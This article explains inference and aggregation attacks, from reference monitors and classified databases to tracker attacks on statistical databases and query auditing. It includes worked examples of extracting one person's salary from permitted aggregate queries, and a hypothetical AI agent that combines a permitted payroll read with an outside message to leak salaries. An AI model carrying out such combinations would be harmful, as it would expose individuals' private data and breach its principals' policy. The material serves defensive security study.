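# Inference and aggregation attacks: when individually permitted accesses add up to a forbidden outcome

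## What are inference and aggregation attacks?

Inference and aggregation attacks combine individually permitted requests to reach an outcome that a computer system's rules forbid. The terms come from database security, where researchers working on military and government systems gave them their present meaning in the 1980s and 1990s.

The simplest case is a personnel database. Everyone on an organisation's staff may read a list of employees' names and a list of the salaries it pays, but who earns what is secret. Sushil Jajodia, a database security researcher at George Mason University, used this example in a workshop paper that Burns (1993) printed in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*. Jajodia identified the secret as the exact link between a name and a salary, which appears on neither list.

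Suppose one list names three employees, Adams, Baker and Clark, and another gives their salaries, 48,000, 55,000 and 90,000. If the salaries are in random order, someone who reads both lists can't tell which of the six possible pairings is right. But if both lists are sorted by employee number, each salary is in the same position as its owner's name, so the two lists together reveal who earns what. In 1989, Teresa Lunt of the research institute SRI International warned about lists sorted in the same order.

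### Checking every access

An access is one operation that a system can allow or deny, such as querying a database or reading a file. A policy is the set of rules about who may do or learn what. Systems usually enforce a policy with a per-access check, which decides on each access without considering what the same user did earlier.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a component called a reference monitor to check each access. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that a legitimate user might be hostile. Every attempt by a user or program to reach data, another program or a device has to pass through the monitor, which compares the attempt with a list of authorised types of access. The list can be pictured as a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each file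 or device, and the permitted operations, such as "read" or "write", in each cell. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that no access bypass it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that set out eight design principles, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They imagined a wall around each protected object, with a door where a guard checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. The principle requires a foolproof way of identifying who is making each request, and the checks have to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Designers should also be suspicious of any scheme that saves time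 by storing the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since.

That warning about stored results is the only part of the principle that concerns the past, and it addresses only the risk that old permissions go stale. Complete mediation requires the guard to check every access, but it doesn't specify what the guard must take into account. A guard who looks for the visitor's name on a list satisfies the principle, and so does a guard who first looks up everything the visitor has carried out of the building since January.

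In the salary case, an ordinary employee's row in Anderson's grid has "read" under both the list of names and the list of salaries. The organisation can add a column for the combined list and leave the employee's cell empty, so that the monitor refuses every request the employee makes for it. The employee can still read the two permitted lists and match them up on paper, and the monitor can't prevent this because the matching involves no request.

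Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a file's owner may wish to release averages but no individual figures, and that someone might then work out the figures by statistical tests without accessing them directly. They left this problem to research projects of the time. Their tutorial covered only direct access to stored information, which they conceded was perhaps the chief defect of their approach, since they saw no conceptual reason to treat direct and indirect access differently.

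### The inference problem

Two decades later, the US National Computer Security Center, which published the government's criteria for secure computers, issued a survey of what researchers had learned about the gap. The survey, *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems* (Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996), deals mainly with databases in which every item has a classification level and every user has a clearance. Users may see items at or below their clearance level.

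They define the inference problem as authorised users deducing higher-level information from the lower-level data they are allowed to see. The problem is hard because users can make deductions from many kinds of information. Besides the values in the database, they can use the names of tables and columns, the existence of a record, or the fact that a value has changed or disappeared.

Even a rule for keeping data consistent can reveal secret information. In another of Jajodia's examples, a database holds an open number A and a secret number B, and enforces a published rule that A + B must stay below 20. A user who sees that A is 15 can infer that B is below 5 without reading B.

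Much of the information used in these inferences comes from outside the database. In the volume that Burns edited, Thomas Garvey, Lunt and Mark Stickel extended the salary case. A designer stores names and salaries separately, with no open link between them, and later adds each employee's start date to the salary table because nobody regards start dates as sensitive. But colleagues tend to know when someone joined. Anyone who remembers Baker's first day can look up that date in the salary table and, if only one person started then, read Baker's pay. If four people started that day, the user has four candidate records. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel therefore considered the secret at risk when the user plausibly knows the outside fact and few records match it.

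They sorted such leaks, which they called inference channels, by how much the user has to add to the open data. In a logical channel, the user can prove the secret from the open data alone. In an abductive channel, the proof also requires assuming that the user knows some further fact, such as Baker's start date. In a probabilistic channel, the user can infer only how likely the secret is. Their example of a probabilistic channel is a military flight whose destination is secret, while the aircraft's range, payload and departure airfield are not. The range and payload rule out most airports, and knowing which of the rest can handle such an aircraft narrows the set further.

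A leak of this kind may be too weak to matter. Jajodia described a case in which the amount of fuel loaded onto a plane hints at its destination. So many destinations need the same amount that the hint is almost worthless, and preventing it would mean giving a secret clearance to everyone who fuels planes. The practical question is therefore often how much an inference narrows the possibilities and what it would take to prevent it.

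To make the search for such channels manageable, Dorothy Denning, who wrote several of the early papers on the subject, proposed limiting it to inferences whose starting points and conclusions both lie in the database. Ashby and colleagues pointed out that real adversaries will use whatever else they know. They concluded that no general solution exists, because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. Classifying everything at the highest level and clearing every user for it does remove the problem completely, but people then hold clearances they should not have, and the organisation can hardly work. In *A systematic literature review of inference strategies*, Woodall and Brereton (2010) found 127 ways of inferring secret information from permitted information, in 63 sources.

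### The aggregation problem

The aggregation problem arises when a collection of items is more sensitive than any single item in it. Ashby and colleagues divided the problem into two kinds, which need quite different defences.

In data association, items of different kinds are harmless separately but sensitive when linked, as with names and salaries. The link may also be between two separate entities, such as a commercial company and a government agency. Their identities are public, but the fact that a particular company is the contractor for a particular agency may be secret. This secret is a specific fact, so a designer can store it in its own table with a stricter label.

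In cardinal aggregation, a collection of many items of the same sort is sensitive because of its size. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues asked what the agency is trying to protect. It might be the total number of staff, the strength of each department, or the presence of people with special skills, and a sensible rule would differ in each case.

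Similarly, information about any one unit in an army is open, but the full list of units is classified, presumably because someone could add up the combat units to estimate the army's fighting strength. Adding up only the communications units might give much the same estimate, so a rule that covers only combat units would not prevent this. A third example is a list of faults in a computer network. Knowing about one or two broken circuits doesn't help a saboteur, but a list of all of them may reveal that the network now depends on a single remaining connection, which the saboteur can then target.

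In all these cases the organisation has good reason to leave single items open. Staff need to look up telephone numbers, and technicians need to know which circuit is down. But it is hard to say how many items someone can see before the collection becomes sensitive. Ashby and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary technology company whose secret research fields an outsider could guess from its employees' degrees. The company leaves each employee's degree open but restricts the collection, so it has to decide whether a collection means the degrees of everyone on one project, of ten employees, or of ten per cent of the workforce.

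Some organisations set a limit on how many records can be combined before the collection becomes classified. Victoria Ashby examined classification guides for US military systems and reported to the workshop in Burns's volume that, for some army systems, more than five records together were secret while fewer were unclassified. Suppose a database enforces this by returning at most five records per query. A user can still retrieve a table of 1,000 records with 200 permitted queries. Ashby and colleagues described the same problem with views, the stored queries through which many databases show each user a limited part of a table, because an ordinary view keeps no record of what the user has already seen.

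Several people at the workshop doubted that such rules make sense. They thought the rules should protect the information one could infer from the records, and that the number five had no particular connection with it. Ashby and colleagues cited Catherine Meadows for the harsher opinion that cardinal rules are fundamentally unsound. The criticism of the number seems right, but the practical conflict behind the rule remains, because people need to use individual items and must not collect all of them.

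Inference and aggregation are therefore different kinds of thing. Ashby and colleagues called inference a vulnerability that lets users work out what they should not know. They treated aggregation as a class of policy, in which someone declares a collection more sensitive than its parts, often to make an inference harder. Without such a declaration, there is no aggregation problem. Writers have not always kept to this usage. Jajodia's own workshop paper treats aggregation and data association as parts of the inference problem, and reserves the word "aggregation" for cases like the telephone book.

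### Direct disclosure and covert channels

In a direct disclosure, the system gives protected information to someone who has no right to it, as when a user with a low clearance runs a query that returns a secret record. In an inference, the system gives the user only permitted information, from which the user deduces protected information, often with less than complete certainty. Rules on data association usually aim to prevent direct disclosure of the link between items, while most rules on cardinal aggregation aim to prevent an inference from the collection.

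In a covert channel, a program with access to secrets passes them to an accomplice with a low clearance through a side effect that the designers never meant for communication. The program may do this because someone has planted malicious code in it. Jajodia noted that this takes two active parties, one on each side of the barrier, and a code they share. An inference takes only one party, on the low side, and unlike a covert channel it can reveal a secret that isn't in the system. The user in the flight example could work out the destination from a database that has never contained it.

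The US government's criteria of the time graded secure systems. B1 was the lowest grade that required a system to enforce classification labels, and A1, the highest grade, required verified protection. Higher grades gave increasing assurance against covert channels, but Ashby and colleagues wrote that an A1 system is just as effective, or ineffective, as a B1 system against inference and aggregation. Information can leak even when the monitor works perfectly, because the leak comes from what the data mean and how they relate to one another. No vendor can know that in advance about a customer's payroll or troop list, so Ashby and colleagues assigned the problem to the people who design and approve each particular system.

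### From knowledge to effects

So far, the forbidden outcome has been someone learning something. The same pattern appears when the outcome is an event in the world, and AI agents have made such cases common. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by making a series of tool calls, which are requests to outside software, such as to read a file or send a message. The model chooses each call based on what earlier calls returned.

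Suppose an agent in a company's finance office may read the payroll file, because it prepares the monthly summary, and may send messages to outside addresses, because it answers suppliers' questions. Company policy forbids sending payroll data outside the company. The agent reads the payroll file and then sends a supplier a message containing several salaries. The agent is allowed to make both kinds of call, but together these two break the policy. Their order matters, unlike in the example of the two lists, because a message sent before the agent opened the file could not have contained anything from it.

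A per-access check could have stopped this by refusing the read, but that would have made the monthly summary impossible. At the message service, a check that looks only at the sender and the recipient must either refuse all outside messages, which ends the correspondence with suppliers, or let them all through, including this one. A check that also scans the text might catch the salaries if they appear as plain figures, but the agent may have rounded them or described them in words.

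Recent work on agents starts from complete mediation. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argued that a system should decide on authority at every tool call rather than rely on a broad permission granted when the agent starts. They listed "aggregation bounds", limits on what many calls may add up to, among the main gaps in existing mechanisms. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, made a point close to the finance office example, that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Saltzer and Schroeder had described a similar case in 1975, in which a client gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They reported that few computer systems could impose such conditions, and that the mechanisms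 in those systems were incomplete.

A monitor can also fail because the policy is missing a rule. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, comes with a reference monitor that examines each proposed call before it runs. According to its documentation, the monitor cannot enforce a rule that was left out of the policy. If the finance office wrote down only which files the agent may read and which addresses it may write to, the system has no rule about payroll data leaving the company.

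Even if the office had written the rule down, a check on each access could enforce it only with information about other accesses. How much information it needs depends on the rule. For the payroll rule, the check at the message service needs at least a record of whether this agent has already opened the payroll file. For the army's rule, it needs a list of the different records each user has seen. If one clerk copies the names and another copies the salaries, a check that covers each clerk's history separately won't detect a problem, so it would have to compare the two histories.

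A history-based check is one whose decision may depend on earlier accesses. Theorists have worked out what such a check must remember to enforce a given rule, but a log of past accesses is of little use unless someone knows which combinations reveal the secret. Most of the early research, as Jajodia noted, dealt with statistical databases, which give out only counts, totals and averages. Identifying the revealing combinations in these databases is a matter of arithmetic, because a user can calculate a refused answer from permitted ones.

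## How can permitted statistical queries expose one person's record?

*Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, a 1989 survey by Adam and Wortmann, describes a hospital where doctors may open a patient's whole file but researchers may ask only for statistics such as counts and averages. A researcher describes a group by its characteristics, such as men aged 42 who work for a particular company, and the database returns a figure for the matching records, which are called the query set.

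A list of statistics can identify people if its groups are small. Adam and Wortmann quoted a report that in 1963 the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 doctors in Illinois. The list had more than two dozen categories, each subdivided by specialty and area, and readers could pick out individual doctors.

### Limits on the size of the group

The obvious defence is to check each query separately and refuse any that matches fewer than k records, where the administrator chooses k. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz tested this defence on an invented table of twelve people at a university, with salaries in thousands of dollars.

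| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 |
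| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 |

Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science and wants to find out her salary. If the database has no minimum number of records that a query must match, the user can ask how many people fit that description, learn that there is only one, and then ask for the sum of their salaries, which is Dodd's salary. If a query must match at least two records (k = 2), the database refuses both queries.

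But the user can also ask about everyone who is not a female professor of computer science. Those eleven people earn 179 in total. All twelve people earn 194 in total, so Dodd's salary is the difference, 15. A query about a large group can therefore expose the few people it leaves out, so the database must also refuse any query that matches more than n - k records, where n is the total number of records. Here n is 12, so the database answers queries that match between 2 and 10 people.

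This rule also refuses the total for all twelve people, but the user can work it out by adding two permitted totals, the seven men's earnings of 104 and the five women's earnings of 90. Denning noted in her 1982 textbook, *Cryptography and Data Security*, that a database may as well release such totals.

### The individual tracker

A tracker is a query condition that lets a user compute a refused statistic from permitted ones. Jan Schlörer of the University of Ulm devised the earliest kind, the individual tracker, which splits what the user knows about the target into two parts.

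In Dodd's case, one part is "female" and the other is "professor of computer science". The user asks for the total salary of all the women, which is 90, and then for the total salary of the women who are not professors of computer science. These are Cook, Flynn, Irons and Knapp, who together earn 75. Only Dodd is missing from the second total, so she earns 90 - 75 = 15. The two queries match five people and four people, well inside the range of 2 to 10. Subtracting the counts, 5 - 4 = 1, confirms that only Dodd fits the description.

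Schlörer's original version used only counts, and the user had to guess. Refusing to give out sums would therefore not have protected Dodd if users could select people by salary. A user could ask how many women either are not professors of computer science or earn 25. The answer is four, the same as the number of women who are not professors of computer science, so Dodd doesn't earn 25. When the user tries 15, the count rises to five, which shows that she earns 15.

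If one of the two groups is too small to ask about, the user can add the same irrelevant people to both, and they cancel out in the subtraction. The user still needs a description that fits only the target. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department can't separate her from Irons, because the database will report only that the two of them earn 18 together. The user also has to construct a new tracker for each target.

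### The general tracker

Denning and colleagues removed that last restriction with the general tracker, a single condition that works for every refused query on the database. Call the refused group C and the tracker T. For counts and sums alike,

figure for C = figure for (C or T) + figure for (C or not T) - figure for everyone.

The formula works because everybody is either in T or outside it. A person who is not in C belongs to exactly one of the two groups on the right, while a person in C belongs to both. Adding the two figures therefore counts everyone once and the members of C one extra time. The user gets the figure for everyone by adding the figures for T and not T.

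With T = "male", everyone's salaries total 104 + 90 = 194. The group "female professor of computer science, or male" consists of Dodd and the seven men, who earn a total of 119. The group "female professor of computer science, or not male" is the five women, who earn a total of 90. Dodd's salary is therefore 119 + 90 - 194 = 15. Because Dodd is a woman, the 90 cancels out, and the attack amounts to subtracting the men's total from the total for the men and Dodd, 119 - 104.

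T qualifies as a general tracker if it matches at least 2k and at most n - 2k records. This condition guarantees that the database will answer every query in the calculation:

- T itself matches between 2k and n - 2k records, which is inside the permitted range of k to n - k. The people outside T number n minus the size of T, which is also between 2k and n - 2k.
- If the database refused C for being too small, C has fewer than k members. The group "C or T" is at least as large as T, so it has at least 2k members. It has fewer than (n - 2k) + k = n - k members, so it isn't too large either.
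- The same reasoning applies to "C or not T", because the group outside T is within the same bounds as T.

With k = 2, a general tracker for the table must match between four and eight people. "Male" matches seven, so it qualifies. The four queries match seven, five, eight and five people, and the database permits all of them.

The method also works when the database refuses C because it matches too many people. The user computes the figure for the few people outside C and subtracts it from the total. For example, "male or a professor" matches everyone except Irons. The user finds that Irons earns 107 + 90 - 194 = 3, so the other eleven earn a total of 194 - 3 = 191.

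### How easy trackers are to find

Five of the eight single characteristics in the table are general trackers when k = 2: male, female, computer science, mathematics and professor. Users can also combine characteristics. Sex, department and position divide the twelve people into ten distinguishable classes, which a user can combine into 1,023 different non-empty groups. Of these, 802 have between 4 and 8 members, so a user who picked a group at random would have a 78 per cent chance of picking a tracker.

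Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if the database has at least 4k records and queries can distinguish at least 2k + 1 classes of people. With fewer classes, a tracker may or may not exist. For example, when k = 2 and the database has eight people, a tracker must contain exactly four of them. Classes of 1, 1, 1 and 5 people can't be combined to make four, but if there are two classes of four, each is a tracker. The databases most useful for research distinguish many kinds of people, so they are the most certain to have a tracker.

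Denning and colleagues also cited a calculation by Schlörer showing that, in databases where all the values of a characteristic are equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible groups are trackers. Instead of guessing, a user can find a tracker with an algorithm that Denning and Schlörer published in 1980. It starts with one group that is too small and another that contains everyone, then enlarges the first and shrinks the second in a binary search until either has a suitable size. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. Denning reported that when they tried the algorithm on a medical database, one or two queries were often enough.

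The individual tracker takes more searching because the user has to find a way to split the description. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics uniquely identified 98 of 100 patients drawn at random from a medical database. Ten characteristics can be split in 1,024 ways (2^10), so the search takes at most about that many queries.

### Raising the limit

A larger k makes trackers rarer. No general tracker can exist once k exceeds n/4, because 2k is then larger than n - 2k. But the database then refuses queries on about half of all possible group sizes, which Denning thought was probably already too many for most statistical work.

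It doesn't stop the attacks either. Denning and colleagues' double tracker, which uses a pair of conditions, can work for k up to n/3, and Schlörer's later "union trackers" can work when k is close to n/2. The attacker combines the target with a group that doesn't include her. Suppose k = 5, so the university's database answers only queries that match five, six or seven people. The five men who are not administrators earn 74 in total. A query for those men and the female professors of computer science matches six people, who earn 89 in total. The difference is again 15, which is what the target earns.

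Denning concluded that controls restricting only the sizes of query sets "are doomed to failure". The argument doesn't depend on a poor choice of k. Each query in these attacks covers a large enough group to be permitted, but the difference between two groups identifies Dodd, and checking one query at a time can't detect that.

Companies still offer minimum group sizes, and their documentation now acknowledges the weakness. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Clean Rooms, a service that lets firms analyse their combined data without showing each other the records. Its *Considerations and limitations* gives an example in which a sales department's salaries total 1,000,000, or 950,000 without an employee called Jane. Both queries pass the size check, and together they reveal that Jane earns 50,000. Snowflake, which hosts databases, says in *Aggregation policies* that someone with enough attempts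 could work out a value from an individual row, and recommends the policies for partners the customer already trusts to some degree.

Attackers no longer have to design the queries themselves. *QueryCheetah* (2024) presented a program that automatically searches for sets of queries that reveal a chosen person's data. "Difference-like" queries, in which one condition selects the target and a matching one excludes them, accounted for 98 per cent of the accuracy of the attacks it found. When the program could use a wider range of conditions, looser versions of these queries still accounted for 97 per cent on one of the test datasets.

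AI agents that turn a request in ordinary language into a series of database queries add another route. In their study of these agents, *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warned that legitimate queries may together disclose something that no single one reveals, and that conventional access controls may not detect this.

### Limits on overlap

A tracker needs groups of different sizes, so a database might try to stop it by answering only queries about groups of one fixed size. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton showed in *Secure Databases* (1979) that this is not enough. A user could ask for the total salary of each group of three among four people, including Dodd. Each person appears in three of the four answers, so adding the answers and dividing by three gives the total for all four people. Subtracting the answer that leaves Dodd out gives her salary.

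In this attack any two groups share two of their three members, and the groups in a tracker attack also overlap heavily. Dobkin and colleagues therefore studied a limit on overlap, where the database refuses a query if its group shares more than r records with the group for any query already answered. To enforce this limit, the database has to store who was in each earlier group.

They proved that such a limit forces an attacker to ask a minimum number of questions. Let every query cover exactly s records, and suppose the attacker already knows m of the values. To work out one more value from sums, the attacker needs at least

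1 + (s - 1 - m)/r

queries. The reason is that every other unknown value has to cancel out, and a value can cancel out only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query brings in s values. Apart from the target and the m known values, all of them have to appear again, and each later query can repeat at most r of them.

For groups of 100 with an overlap of at most 10, an attacker who knows none of the values in advance needs at least 1 + 99/10 = 10.9 queries, which rounds up to 11. If the attacker already knows 20 of the values, the minimum falls to 9. Adam and Wortmann judged that in typical settings this bound would not hinder an attacker in practice.

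The bound is a minimum, and an actual attack may take more. For an overlap of at most one record, Dobkin and colleagues found an attack that takes 2s - 1 queries, provided that the database has at least s² - s + 1 records. With groups of three, the attacker needs at least three queries by the bound, and five are enough. Denning set out the five-query pattern in symbols, and it works on the university's table:

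| Group | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Adams, Engel, Flynn | 60 |
| Grady, Irons, Jones | 33 |
| Adams, Grady, Dodd | 45 |
| Engel, Irons, Dodd | 36 |
| Flynn, Jones, Dodd | 57 |

No two of these groups have more than one person in common. The last three totals add up to 138 and include Dodd three times and each of the other six people once. The first two totals add up to 93 and include the same six people without Dodd. The difference is 45, which is three times Dodd's salary.

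The attacker must be able to choose exactly who is in each group. Dobkin and colleagues assumed that users can list the records they want, which a statistical database shouldn't allow. Denning pointed out that users who can only select people by description must know a description that singles out each person in the groups, and that this may make the attack much harder in practice. It is possible in the university's table because no two of the seven people involved have the same sex, department and position. The attack could not have used Baker, because Hayes is also a male professor of mathematics.

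An overlap limit can make a small database completely safe from this kind of calculation, but only by allowing very few queries. Suppose the university answers only queries about exactly five people, and any two queries may share at most one person. An attacker with no prior knowledge needs at least 1 + 4/1 = 5 queries. The first query covers five people, the second must add at least four new ones, and the third at least three more, which accounts for all twelve people in the database. A fourth query would need at least two people who have not yet appeared. The database can therefore answer only three different queries and must refuse all others, including those from honest users.

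### What the limit costs honest users

Ordinary statistical work depends on overlapping groups. A researcher studying pay wants totals for everyone, for men, for women and for professors. In the university's table, four of the five women are professors, so the database can't release the totals for both women and professors unless the overlap limit r is at least 4. Once it has published the total for the whole staff, it must refuse every query about more than r people. In their 1983 survey, *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlörer wrote that an overlap limit makes a database useless for statistical studies and has no practical interest.

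The check also takes a lot of computation, because the database has to compare each new query set with all the earlier ones. If it keeps a separate history for each user, two people can divide an attack between them. One asks for the total salary of the men, the other asks for the combined total for the men and the female professors of computer science, and neither history contains an overlap. If the database keeps one history for everybody, one researcher's queries reduce the answers available to all the others.

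Even a strict limit does not stop some other kinds of query from exposing a record. Suppose users may ask for medians, and someone knows that no two people in the groups have the same salary. The median salary of Irons, Dodd and Adams is 15, and so is that of Grady, Dodd and Engel. Only one person can earn 15, so that person must be in both groups. Because the groups overlap only in Dodd, the salary must be Dodd's.

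Google's Ads Data Hub, which lets advertisers query data about the people who saw their advertisements, uses a milder form of overlap check. Google's *Difference checks* explains that the service compares a new result with the user's earlier ones and may filter it out if they have many people in common. According to Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub*, each row of a result must also cover about 50 people when these checks are on, or about 20 when the service adds random noise to the answers instead.

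Checking for groups that nearly coincide interferes with ordinary research much less than forbidding almost all overlap, and it works well for catching the subtraction that exposed Jane's salary. But no two groups in the five queries about Dodd are that similar. To recognise that attack, a database would have to work out what all its answers imply together, instead of comparing queries two at a time.

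## Can a database that remembers past queries refuse in time?

Query auditing is a history-based check for statistical databases. The database keeps its past queries and answers, and an auditor program refuses a new query if its answer, combined with earlier ones, would disclose protected information. Queries that are allowed get exact answers. Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2008), in *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy*, noted that statisticians generally prefer exact answers to ones with random noise added, because their data already contain collection errors and people base important decisions on the results.

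### Answers as equations

Auditing works best for sums of ordinary numbers, because each answer gives the user one linear equation. Suppose the database has answered three queries about Adams, Dodd, Irons and Lord, four members of the university's computer science department. In the table, a 1 means the query covers that person.

| Query | Adams | Dodd | Irons | Lord | Total salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
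| Professors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Women | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Students | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The auditor adds and subtracts rows to eliminate as many unknowns as it can, as one does with simultaneous equations at school. It arrives at

- Adams + Lord = 23
- Dodd - Lord = 12
- Irons + Lord = 6

Each line still contains two people, so the user can't calculate anyone's salary. If a line contained only one person, the answers would have disclosed that person's salary.

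Suppose the user now asks for the total salary of Adams and Irons, which is 23. Adding this to the professors' total and subtracting the women's gives 35 + 23 - 18 = 40, which is twice Adams's salary. The other three salaries follow, so the auditor must refuse. If the user asks about Adams and Lord instead, the total is also 23, but the user could already work it out from the first line, so the auditor can answer. Both groups have two members, and neither shares more than one person with any earlier group, so a limit on size or overlap would treat them alike.

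The same test stops the five-query attack on Dodd in the previous section. The auditor would answer the first four queries and refuse the fifth.

The auditor can discard any query whose answer follows from earlier ones, such as the total for Adams and Lord. A database with n records allows at most n queries that don't follow from one another, so the history fits in an n-by-n table however long the database runs. According to Nabar and colleagues' survey, checking q queries takes a number of steps that grows as n³ + n²q. For 1,000 records, n³ is a billion, which is manageable, but for 100,000 records it is a million times larger.

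In 1982, Francis Chin and Gultekin Ozsoyoglu proposed Audit Expert, an auditor for sum queries. They intended it to run dynamically, but *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* describes it as suitable only for small databases when used that way.

### Yes/no data

The equations test assumes that a value could be any number at all. When the possible values are limited, the same answers can reveal more. Vitaly Shmatikov, in the lecture *Query Auditing*, gave an example with four unknowns:

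- x + y + w = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If these are ordinary numbers, there are infinitely many solutions and none of the four is determined. But suppose they record whether four patients have HIV, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The last two equations imply that x and y are equal. If both were 1, w would be -1, which is impossible. So both are 0, and z and w are 1. The user has learned all four patients' HIV status from answers that the equations test would have allowed.

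To detect this, the auditor has to decide, given a list of groups and the number of positive patients in each, whether some patient has the same status in every solution. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan showed that this problem is coNP-complete, as Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) reported in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*. A method that is fast in every case would therefore exist only if P = NP. That would mean every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

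Jonsson and Krokhin also gave a short proof based on a puzzle already known to be hard. The puzzle lists many groups of three people and asks whether one can mark some of the people so that every group contains exactly one marked person. Here is a slightly changed version of their argument. Suppose every group also includes another patient, Una, and the database has reported exactly one positive patient in each group of four. Una could be positive and everyone else negative. Her status is in doubt only if the answers also allow her to be negative, and in that case marking the positive patients solves the puzzle. An auditor that could always tell quickly whether the answers expose Una could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

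This result concerns the worst case, in which queries can cover arbitrary groups. Real users select people by conditions such as age, and Nabar and colleagues' survey reports an efficient method for yes/no data when every query covers a consecutive range, such as everyone aged 30 to 39. Fast auditors exist for sums alone and for maximums alone, but none can exist for the two together unless P = NP. Auditing sums of ordinary numbers is feasible, so Cynthia Dwork's description of query auditing as computationally infeasible, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, is too broad for that case, but it is fair for a database that has to answer many kinds of question about many kinds of data.

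### How refusals leak

An offline auditor checks whether a list of answered queries has already disclosed protected information. An online auditor decides whether to answer each new query as it arrives. A seemingly easy way to build an online auditor from an offline one is to compute the true answer to the new query, run the offline test on the history with that answer added, and refuse if the test finds a disclosure.

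Suppose such an auditor has told a user that the highest of five salaries is 10. The user asks for the highest of the first four, and the auditor refuses. An answer of 10 would have been safe, because it wouldn't show which of the four earns 10 or what the fifth person earns. The true answer must therefore be lower, so the user learns from the refusal that the fifth person earns 10, which is what the refusal was meant to protect.

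Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim identified this problem in 2005. Most earlier work had treated offline and online auditing as interchangeable. In another example, the database reports that three numbers add up to 15 and then refuses to give the largest. The largest can't be below 5, or the sum would be too small. If it were above 5, the answer wouldn't determine any of the three numbers, so the database would have given it. The refusal therefore reveals that all three are 5. In his thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi wrote that an attacker could use some of the earlier auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

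Yes/no data make the leak easy to exploit. If everyone in a group is positive or everyone is negative, the count would reveal each person's status, so the auditor refuses to give it. A patient who is refused the count for a group that includes her learns that everyone else in it shares her status.

Nabar and colleagues point out in their survey that refusing some harmless queries at random, to hide the reason for other refusals, doesn't prevent leakage in general. They add that the auditor would have to remember its random refusals, or the user could repeat a query until it was answered. The user could also reword the query, and deciding whether two differently worded queries are equivalent can be very slow. In a rich enough query language, no program can do it in all cases.

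### Simulatable auditing

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim solved this by deciding whether to answer a query without using its true answer. An auditor is simulatable if a second program could always reach the same decision from only the queries so far and the answers to the earlier ones. The user has all of this information and could run that program too. A refusal the user can predict reveals nothing new, so the auditor can also leave refused queries out of its history.

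The equations test for sums meets this definition because it uses only the ones and zeros that show who was in each group, not the totals. The limits on size and overlap meet it too. For other queries, a general rule is to consider every set of data that fits the earlier answers, and refuse if the new answer would disclose someone's value in any of them. Researchers have built simulatable auditors for maximums and minimums in this way, and Nabar, Marthi and colleagues extended them to mixtures of the two in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (2006).

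The drawback is that the auditor also refuses queries whose true answers would be harmless. Once the user knows that the highest of five salaries is 10, the auditor must refuse to give the highest of the first four, because it might be lower, which would reveal that the fifth salary is 10. If exactly one person earns 10, and each of the five is equally likely to be that person, the refusal is unnecessary four times out of five. In the example with the sum of 15, the auditor must refuse to give the largest number, although the answer would be dangerous only if all three numbers were 5.

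The general rule makes a database of yes/no data useless. Any count might turn out to be zero, which would reveal that everyone in the group is negative, so the auditor has to refuse every query. Shmatikov concluded from the same difficulty that an auditor of such data should check the actual values, but then its refusals can leak information about them.

In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), Lu, Vaidya and colleagues proposed an alternative that covers sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics together. Their auditor works out everything each refusal reveals and uses this, along with the past answers, to decide whether to answer the next query. It therefore has to keep a record of what its refusals revealed, which a simulatable auditor doesn't need.

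### How many queries get an answer

Nabar, Marthi and colleagues analysed a sequence of random sum queries over ordinary numbers and found that an auditor should first have to refuse only after a number of queries proportional to n, the number of records. No auditor could do much better, since n answers that don't follow from one another determine all n values. If the database instead forbids any two queries from sharing more than one person, and each query covers a tenth of the records, it can answer only about ten different queries, however large it is.

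But random groups are a poor model of what people ask. Researchers select groups by conditions, and they need some figures much more than others. Nabar and colleagues' survey gives the example of the total number of HIV-positive people in a country. An auditor that has already answered many narrower queries might have to refuse that one, and few people would then find the database useful, even if it could have answered many random queries.

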